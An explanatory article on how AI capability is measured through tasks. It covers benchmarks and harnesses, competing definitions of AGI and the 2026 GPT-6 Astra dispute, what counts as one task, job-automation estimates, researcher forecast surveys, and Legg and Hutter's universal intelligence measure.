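# Task performance, generality and speed in the measurement of AI capability

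## Why AI capability is described in terms of tasks

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can reliably do under suitable conditions. Developers, researchers and governments mostly describe capability as success on tasks, such as that a model can pass the bar exam, find a bug in a large program or beat a ninth-dan player at Go. A task here means a unit of work with a starting situation, a goal, permitted resources and a way to judge success. Regulators and investors act on these descriptions, so their exact meaning matters.

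People describe AI capability in terms of tasks because a claim about capability cannot be checked until someone picks the tasks and decides what counts as success. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man named Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The obvious way to find out is to hand him vases whose origin the examiner already knows and count his correct verdicts. Each vase is a small task, and the choice of vases matters. If the examiner uses Yuan dynasty vases, a good result supports a claim about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Testing a claim that a language model can reason or write software likewise depends on which tasks are chosen.

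### Benchmarks, harnesses and reference persons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Because the set is fixed, researchers don't have to invent a new test for each model, and two laboratories working a year apart can compare their results. However, a fixed set may come to differ from what people care about, which Harding and Sharadin call an operationalisation gap. For example, a benchmark of film reviews in general may be a poor guide to how a model will perform if it is mostly used on reviews of romantic comedies. Some abilities may never have a good benchmark. Harding and Sharadin's examples include making scientific discoveries, writing beautiful poetry and organising one particular person's calendar.

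A language model cannot attempt a task by itself. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software splits the text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token and repeats the process until the reply is complete. For longer tasks, developers add a harness, or scaffold, which gives the model tools and memory and manages its steps. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the reply specifies, sends back the result, and repeats this until the task ends or the budget runs out.

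The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. A score alone would be hard to interpret, since nobody knows in advance how hard the games are. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation behind the benchmark measured human performance for comparison. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. For each level, it then took the median number of actions among the players who finished. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels.

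The human in such a comparison is the reference person, and the same AI score could look superhuman or mediocre depending on who that person is. ARC Prize's median leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level. Its reference person is therefore a typical successful player, who is probably somewhat better at the games than a typical member of the public. A benchmark of legal or medical work would need a different reference person.

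### Performance on an occasion and capability

The figure of 96% comes from one of two harnesses used to test the same model, Astra. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize recorded a best score of 99.9% with it. At low reasoning effort the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

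Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that makes sense of results like these. Roughly, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under suitable conditions. More exactly, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, a harness, a way of sampling tokens) under which it reliably succeeds across the tasks for X when its output is best explained as directed at X. "Trying" is shorthand for this condition on the output and implies nothing about intentions.

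The definition of capability includes reliability to exclude luck. A program that picks every token at random will very occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. Less extreme cases are more misleading. A system that solves a problem on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), so a single impressive demonstration is weak evidence if its makers could pick it from ten attempts. The definition in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success within a limited amount of computation. The appropriate minimum depends on the use. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, even one success may be a concern.

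A single failure is no better as evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for one: an unlucky generation, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misreads a correct answer. Astra failed too often in the Standard harness for bad luck to explain it, but those failures don't show that it was unable to solve the games, because it solved nearly all of them once the harness kept its earlier reasoning.

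The second harness preserved the model's own reasoning and supplied no solutions, which is closer to letting a player remember earlier moves than to giving hints. The objection that a harness does part of the model's work is stronger for a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such tools. Identical conditions also allow a like-for-like comparison between companies, which gives the foundation a reason to keep reporting the lower score. Harding and Sharadin would disagree, because they argue that identical conditions can handicap one model more than another and that a fair comparison of capability gives each model the conditions that suit it best.

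Success can also be misleading. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be correct, but the model will not have added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin propose a test for such cases, in which the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the phrasing. The model that always answers 57 fails the first part. Real benchmarks have the same problem in a less obvious form. BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as treating a high overlap of words as a sign that it does. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

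The definition makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something. One set of good conditions is enough to show that it can, but if a search for such conditions fails, somebody else may still find them. Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge a case that is difficult for the definition. If training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, under any prompt, most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

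### Level and breadth

Comparing whole systems is harder than measuring a single capability, because the systems may have no tasks in common. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) give the example of a swarm of firefighting drones and a neural network that makes medical diagnoses from images. They argue that an evaluation should predict performance on particular tasks but compare systems by their more general abilities.

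A system's skill at tasks can vary independently of the range of tasks it can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The early models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them for almost anything that text can express. Neither is simply "more capable" than the other, and ranking them on a single scale would require weighing breadth against skill. For this reason, the Levels of AGI table, proposed by Google DeepMind researchers, puts skill and breadth on separate axes.

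"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and much of the disagreement about it comes from treating the two dimensions as one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived with language models, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser reports the argument, predicting the next word is a single narrow task, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it acquires an open-ended range of other abilities. He accepts that people are different, since patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas a language model does not cleanly separate language from reasoning.

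This is a fairly strong argument about breadth, but it doesn't address the view that AGI must also reach some level of performance. It also doesn't answer Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser quotes, who thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Bach's objection is about how a system acquired its abilities rather than how many it has.

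### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Most current definitions set a level of capability by naming some tasks and a human standard. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks are paid work, and the system must do most of it better than humans without a person directing each step. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a change in the labour market could make an unchanged system meet the definition.

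OpenAI has also described AGI more vaguely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

Demis Hassabis sets a much higher bar. He co-founded DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In a January interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He meant *all* literally. The system would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, not just solve a hard equation. He then added physical intelligence, of the kind that athletes have. By October, Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports,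 he was proposing to test a system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity.

Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a machine able to do all this would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done each of these things, but no individual has done all of them. His standard is a composite of the most gifted people in history, while the Charter's is presumably an ordinary worker in each job. A system could meet one standard years before the other.

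At the opposite extreme, a definition can consist of one task. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would be until an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Fortune, 2026), and added that the company would not have to keep its value.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

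These differences became a public argument when OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left others to decide for themselves, and the launch materials made no formal claim. Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. By Marcus's count, Astra met one or two points of a ten-point definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

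Whether Brockman was right depends on which definition of AGI he had in mind. If breadth is enough, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold, Astra is AGI, and so were much weaker models several years earlier. Astra is not AGI under the definition used by Hassabis, who still said in October, when Astra was already on sale, that AGI was two to three years away.

The Charter's definition is harder to apply. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows. These tests cover the right sort of work, but the scores come without a figure for human workers on the same tasks, so they don't show whether Astra can "outperform humans". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent testing by Artificial Analysis, which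 found no gain over OpenAI's previous model on its general index and a lower ranking on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. This evidence does not seem to settle whether Astra meets the Charter's threshold.

The near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the question either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. Astra matched human efficiency on ARC Prize's own games, but the foundation declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world outside them.

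Each camp has accused the other of bending the term. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sold the chips that trained Astra, had a financial incentive to declare victory. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of Marcus's ten requirements look more like requirements for superintelligence, and that independent critics keep moving the goalposts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Suspicion of motives is reasonable on either side, but it doesn't help establish what Astra can do.

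Measuring AI capability by tasks requires deciding what counts as one task, which tasks to include, and how success on them supports a claim about general ability. It also requires deciding how to account for time, since the hours a person needs for a task (the basis of the "time horizons" that researchers assign to AI systems) and the hours the AI takes are different quantities. Another question is whether skill at moving things in the physical world belongs on the same scale as reasoning or on a separate one.

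## What counts as one task

"Fix the bug" could describe many different tasks, because it leaves five things open: the starting situation, the goal, the resources, the time limit and the scorer (the person or program that judges the result). Suppose a program sometimes freezes. A programmer who starts with the name of the faulty file may need ten minutes, while one who starts with a customer's complaint may need a week. Stopping the freeze is a different goal from stopping it without slowing the program down. Being able to run the program as well as read its code is a resource that makes the work much easier. A deadline of an hour rules out methods that a month would allow, such as rewriting the whole component. An automatic test may accept a repair that the program's maintainers would reject as unreadable.

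Changing one part of a task can turn a solved problem into an open one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers for the research project AI Impacts. Computers had already beaten the best human Go players by then, but one of the survey's 39 milestones was for an AI to beat humans at Go after playing only as many games as its opponents had, which gave it far less practice to draw on. Instructions are a resource, as practice is. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without any, and a player who had the rules would face an easier task in the same game.

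### A theory of tasks

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, argues that AI has no theory of tasks comparable to the physics engineers use. An engineer designing a plane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic in eight hours can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means, because physics connects the wind to the plane's behaviour. AI researchers choose tasks case by case and can't say how a board game relates to a set of quiz questions, so they can't compare a system that is good at one with a system that is good at the other. Giving every system the same test may not solve this, because Thórisson and colleagues doubt that any test could suit them all. A standard set of tasks would also favour systems that specialise in it and go out of date as systems improved.

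They would rather describe tasks in physical terms, so that researchers could measure how much two tasks differ. In their sketch, a world is a list of variables with starting values, limits on the values each can take, and rules for how they change. A problem specifies goal states and failure states, and a solution is a sequence of actions that reaches every goal state and avoids every failure state. The problem becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. The task also includes how the agent learns about the problem, whether from a full description, from hints, or only from rewards along the way.

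Their example is a car on a frictionless surface. It starts at rest at position 2 with 10 joules of fuel and must get past position 10 in under 5 seconds with some fuel left. The driver controls only the accelerator, which burns at most 10 joules a second. The car has a mass of 2 and nothing slows it down, so its speed is the square root of the fuel burned so far (½ × 2 × v² = fuel burned).

Thórisson and colleagues present two drives as ways to solve the task, but neither meets all its conditions. At full power the car arrives in 2.863 seconds, but its fuel runs out after 1 second, and the task requires some to be left. At 0.15 joules a second the car arrives with 8.52 joules left, but it takes 9.865 seconds, almost twice the permitted time. Each drive solves a similar task with one condition removed, so even people writing a theory of tasks can switch from one task to another without noticing.

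The same equations show how changing one condition affects who can succeed. A driver who burns fuel as fast as possible and then coasts can meet the deadline on about 2.7 joules, whereas a driver who keeps the power constant needs about 5.8. Both can succeed with 10 joules in the tank, but only the driver who coasts can with 5. With 2 joules, nobody can arrive in time, however skilled, but a deadline of 6 seconds would make the task possible again. Thórisson and colleagues mention that the task could also require the car to stop at the end. Without friction or a brake, that would make it impossible.

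In this theory, the agent's body (its sensors and controls) is part of the task, but its "mind" is not. By that distinction, ARC Prize changed the task when it let Astra run code, because this amounts to giving it a new control. Preserving Astra's earlier reasoning changed only the agent.

The theory is harder to apply outside physics. Nobody can list all the states of the world in which a report is well written, so someone has to judge the report, and that judge's standards become part of the task. The theory also doesn't determine how many tasks a piece of work contains. Joining two problems with "and" makes another problem, so a thousand unrelated problems could count as one task.

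### METR's rule

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. Length would be a poor guide to difficulty if several short tasks strung together counted as one long task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces.

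By this rule, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few hidden details is not one long task either, because many people could each search part of the text. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system. Each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who knows the earlier fixes, so ten programmers could not each do a tenth of the work.

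Repetition makes success less likely if every answer must be correct. A system that has a 99% chance of solving each of 1,000 one-hour problems has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of solving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004), assuming its errors are independent. At 99.9% the chance is 37%. A perfect run would be strong evidence of reliability, but it would not require any skill beyond solving one-hour problems. Thórisson and colleagues propose measuring difficulty by the share of possible action sequences that solve the task, and on that measure the 1,000 problems would be vastly harder than one. METR's rule avoids this by counting work as one task only if its later stages depend on the earlier ones.

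A lot of work falls between METR's clear examples. A publisher could commission thirty writers to write one chapter each of a novel, but the chapters would not make a novel unless somebody first worked out the plot and characters, and somebody afterwards made the chapters consistent. Novelists also discover things in chapter twenty that force them to change chapter two. A novel is therefore one task under METR's rule, while a collection of unrelated stories is many. But the number of tasks also depends on how the work is scored. If a judge marks the prose of each chapter without reading the others, the thirty writers could do very well, and the novel counts as thirty tasks.

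A mathematical proof can be one task or several, depending on what the mathematician is given at the start. Consider a theorem that follows from eight lemmas (smaller results that serve as steps), none of which depends on another. One mathematician needs 10 hours to find this plan, 10 hours to prove each lemma and 10 hours to assemble the proof, for a total of 100 hours. Eight mathematicians could prove the lemmas at the same time and finish in 30 hours. More people would not help unless the plan, the lemmas or the assembly could be divided further. If the list of lemmas is given at the start, most of the remaining work is eight separate ten-hour tasks. Nobody has to find a plan that divides so neatly, which may have been the hardest part of the original work. The tasks may not stay separate, however, because if one lemma turns out to be false, everyone may have to go back to the plan.

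AI makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once and have one assign work to the others. METR counts both parallel workers and parallel AI calls as ways of splitting a task. If a task no longer counted as long once some system could divide it, AI systems would have fewer long tasks left to succeed at as they got better at organising large projects, which would be an odd way to measure progress.

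A better reading emphasizes the word "trivially". A split is trivial if someone who doesn't understand the work could divide it by cutting up a list or a text, then combine the results just by putting them side by side. On this reading, a large software project is one task however many agents work on it, because deciding where to divide it is part of the work. The number of agents is a resource, like the tools and the computing budget.

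There are still borderline cases. Suppose the search through ten million words is for two passages that contradict each other. Cutting the text into 1,000 pieces and searching each one separately no longer works, since the two passages may be in different pieces. Comparing every pair of pieces would work, but it takes 499,500 comparisons. This still divides the work mechanically, but it is so inefficient that a sensible reader would instead take notes and build up a picture of the whole text. METR's rule sets no limit on how much work a split can require and still count as trivial.

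### Grain size

METR's rule excludes loose collections of work, but it doesn't specify how large a task should be. "Treat the patient" and "take the patient's history" are both coherent units, and the first contains the second. The grain size of a description is how finely it divides up work.

Economists who study automation often divide work into tasks the way O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, does. O\*NET lists each occupation's tasks as short statements that begin with a verb, like "record patients' vital signs". Workers rate how important each task is and how often they do it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a version with 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations, an average of 18.5 per occupation.

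An O\*NET statement names an activity but leaves out most parts of a task. To test a model on it, a researcher has to add a particular situation and a way to judge the result. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These success rates cover only tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so they are not shares of jobs, many of which also include meetings, errands and manual work.

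The share of a job that an AI system can do depends on how it is measured. In an invented job with ten steps, a system can do nine, but the tenth takes a person half of the working hours. The system's share is 90% measured by steps, 50% by hours, and zero by jobs completed from end to end. Even if the system did its nine steps instantly, work that used to take 40 hours would still take the worker 20, so the worker could get through at most twice as much as before.

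The 90% depends on how the job is divided into steps. If the list had split the tenth step into ten smaller ones, the same system would do 9 steps out of 19, or 47%. If it had merged the nine easy steps into three, the system would do 3 out of 4, or 75%. Regrouping the steps doesn't change the 50%, although that figure depends on whose hours somebody measured. It doesn't change the end-to-end figure either, but that figure doesn't count partial help and is sensitive to small errors. A system that could do all ten steps with 95% reliability at each would complete the whole job only 60% of the time if its errors were independent and nobody corrected them.

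*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) criticises task-based studies for not distinguishing carefully between full and partial automation of a job. Thresholds can obscure this distinction. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of GPT-4 found that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks are exposed to language models. Euronews reported in March 2023 that 80% of workers "could see their jobs impacted by AI" (cited in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, 2026). That wording is defensible, but 10% of the tasks O\*NET lists for a typical job is about two tasks.

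*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) cites Anthropic data showing that, in early 2025, at least some workers in 36% of occupations used AI for at least 25% of their tasks. An occupation can count toward that 36% even if most of its workers never use AI.

### Two estimates of jobs at risk

Economists have disagreed for years about how many jobs machines could take over, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of unit of analysis. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they asked machine learning experts whether machines could take over whole occupations. They used the answers to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases, with O\*NET's descriptions of tasks and skills as its input. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations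 a score. Frey and Osborne expected jobs to be safer if they required perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may work alone on the accounts all day, while another spends half the week explaining them to clients. The economists analysed the tasks that individual workers do within each occupation and estimated 9% for the United States. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* puts task-level estimates across OECD countries at 9–14%.

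Both teams counted jobs, but one judged each occupation as a whole and the other looked first at what its members do. Both called a job high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above about 70%, and this cut-off probably magnified the difference between their results. A job whose estimate drops from 75% to 65% leaves the count, even though the estimate has changed little.

Writers who repeat such numbers can easily lose track of the unit. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* gives Frey and Osborne's result as 47% of occupations, but the 47% is a share of employment, so a large occupation such as retail sales counted for more than dozens of small ones.

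The lower estimate, 9%, is better founded because it accounts for differences that the higher one ignores. But it may not be right today, because both estimates rest on judgements about machines from before modern language models, and the GPT-4 study found the most exposure in well-paid jobs that require a degree. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* calls the debate unresolved, but reports a practical consensus that occupations are too coarse a unit.

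### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues found an even stranger gap when they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

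This is backwards. An occupation is one large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that could do every task should already be able to do every occupation. If anything, "every task" is the more demanding condition, because it could include tasks that nobody does for a living.

Adamczewski (2024) examined the individual responses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found the gap there too, so it is not an artifact of the statistical analysis. Among researchers asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

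AI Impacts has asked both questions in four surveys. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates from that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
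|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still more than 50 years. Portfolio adds that only about 10% of the invited researchers replied in the latest round, and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. These are reasons to be cautious about the dates, but they don't explain why respondents answer the two questions so differently.

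Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for occupations. In the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee discusses this and other explanations, and doubts that most respondents read the wording so closely.

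Alternatively, respondents may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about what employers will do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets it that way, describing full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. This is a misreading, because both groups received the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but if specialists can misread the question, so can hurried respondents. If this were the whole explanation, researchers would expect employers to go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

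The researchers may have no consistent forecast to report. Grace and colleagues found that those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those asked for dates at fixed probabilities. That difference is large for a change of format, but it is only about a quarter of the difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

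The former employee's best guess is that respondents took "task" to mean something small. They may have thought of well-specified pieces of work, or of mental work only, whereas an occupation brings to mind vague responsibilities and manual work. The rest of the questionnaire would have encouraged this. Before the question about every task, respondents saw four examples from the list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a history essay for school. Before the question about every occupation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated.

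One result supports this guess. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks, and later than "every task". It makes little sense to expect one occupation to take longer than all tasks together, unless "task" meant something narrower than a job. Confusion between feasibility and adoption could also explain the result. A future survey could help by asking the same people both questions. AI Impacts could also check whether respondents who happened to see easier example tasks gave earlier dates for "every task".

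Adamczewski recommends merging the two sets of answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Merging them would discourage people from quoting only the earlier date, which Adamczewski found they usually do. But if respondents understood the questions differently, 2073 is a compromise between answers to two different questions. The forecasts for occupations are also awkward to average, because for 2080 and 2100 one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near one.

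Some forecasters avoid this difficulty by specifying the tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's estimates, made in spring 2026, of when an AI model would reach 80% success on METR's measure for software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past predictions) gave a 50% chance by 2028. The panelists were all forecasting the same outcome, but it covers only long software tasks rather than all tasks.

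Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, preferred to use jobs. Under his "employment test", an AI system has human-level intelligence if it could completely automate economically important jobs, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested making the test precise by listing the jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. But an exam is also a short list of tasks, and a system could pass the driving exam without being able to do everything a haulage company expects of its drivers.

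## Which tasks to count and how to weight them

Once researchers agree on what one task is, they have to decide which tasks to count and how much each one matters. Suppose two AI systems write software, answer customers' letters and plan deliveries. System A succeeds on 90% of the software tasks, 40% of the letters and 30% of the delivery plans, while system B succeeds on 60% of each. If the three kinds of work count equally, B scores higher, with an average of 60% to A's 53%. If software has a weight of 0.7, letters 0.2 and deliveries 0.1, A scores higher, by 74% to 60%.

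Whether a system can do "most tasks" depends on the same choice. If a system counts as able to do a kind of task when it succeeds more than half the time, A can do only one of the three kinds, which is not most of them. But under the second weighting that kind makes up 70% of the work, so A can do most tasks. Neither description is more correct until somebody fixes a set of tasks and a weighting. A claim about "every task" needs a set but no weights, because a single failure refutes it. Weights also make no difference when one system is better at everything. A system that scored 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7 would beat both A and B under any weighting.

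*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn from a probability distribution Q, which gives the likelihood of each task coming up. The definition is mathematically exact, but anyone using it still has to choose Q.

In practice, model rankings change with the choice of tasks. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Newer models in the Llama and Qwen families did not always beat their predecessors on these tasks, although they usually did on standard benchmarks. Roig works for a company that promotes its own benchmark,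 but the result is what one would expect if standard benchmarks give such tasks little weight.

### All computable environments

The broadest possible set contains every task that a computer could in principle pose. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess.

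Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. The total, Υ, is therefore a kind of weighted average, like the scores of A and B.

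Equal weights are impossible because the set of environments is infinite, so any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An intelligent agent should bet on 10, and agents that do so score higher on average under these weights.

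By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how high a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

The weights have a strange consequence if "most tasks" is meant in the ordinary sense. If an activity takes at least 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A million such activities, which could include every job that people do, would together count for far less than the coin game. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the mathematical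 definition. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more.

Another objection is that nobody can compute the score. Showing that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general way to determine which will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test has to approximate it. One approach is to generate random programs as environments and replace K with a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time.

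Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good answer, since an ideal that nobody can measure exactly may still guide the design of better tests.

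A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the reference machine. The length of a program depends on the language, and a translator between two languages adds a fixed number of bits. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching languages can change a task's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The choice of reference machine can determine which agent scores higher. Any reference machine can be changed so that the one-digit program "0" sets up a game of chess, while every other program works as before with a "1" in front of it. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have less than that. If Deep Blue won every game, it would score at least 0.5, which is more than any agent that always lost at chess could score, however well that agent did at everything else.

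Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only simple machines, which would exclude one with the rules of chess built in, and they expect the remaining differences to be minor for highly intelligent agents. But they found no elegant way to single out one machine. Anyone who uses the formula must still choose a machine, and that choice sets the weights.

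### The no-free-lunch theorem

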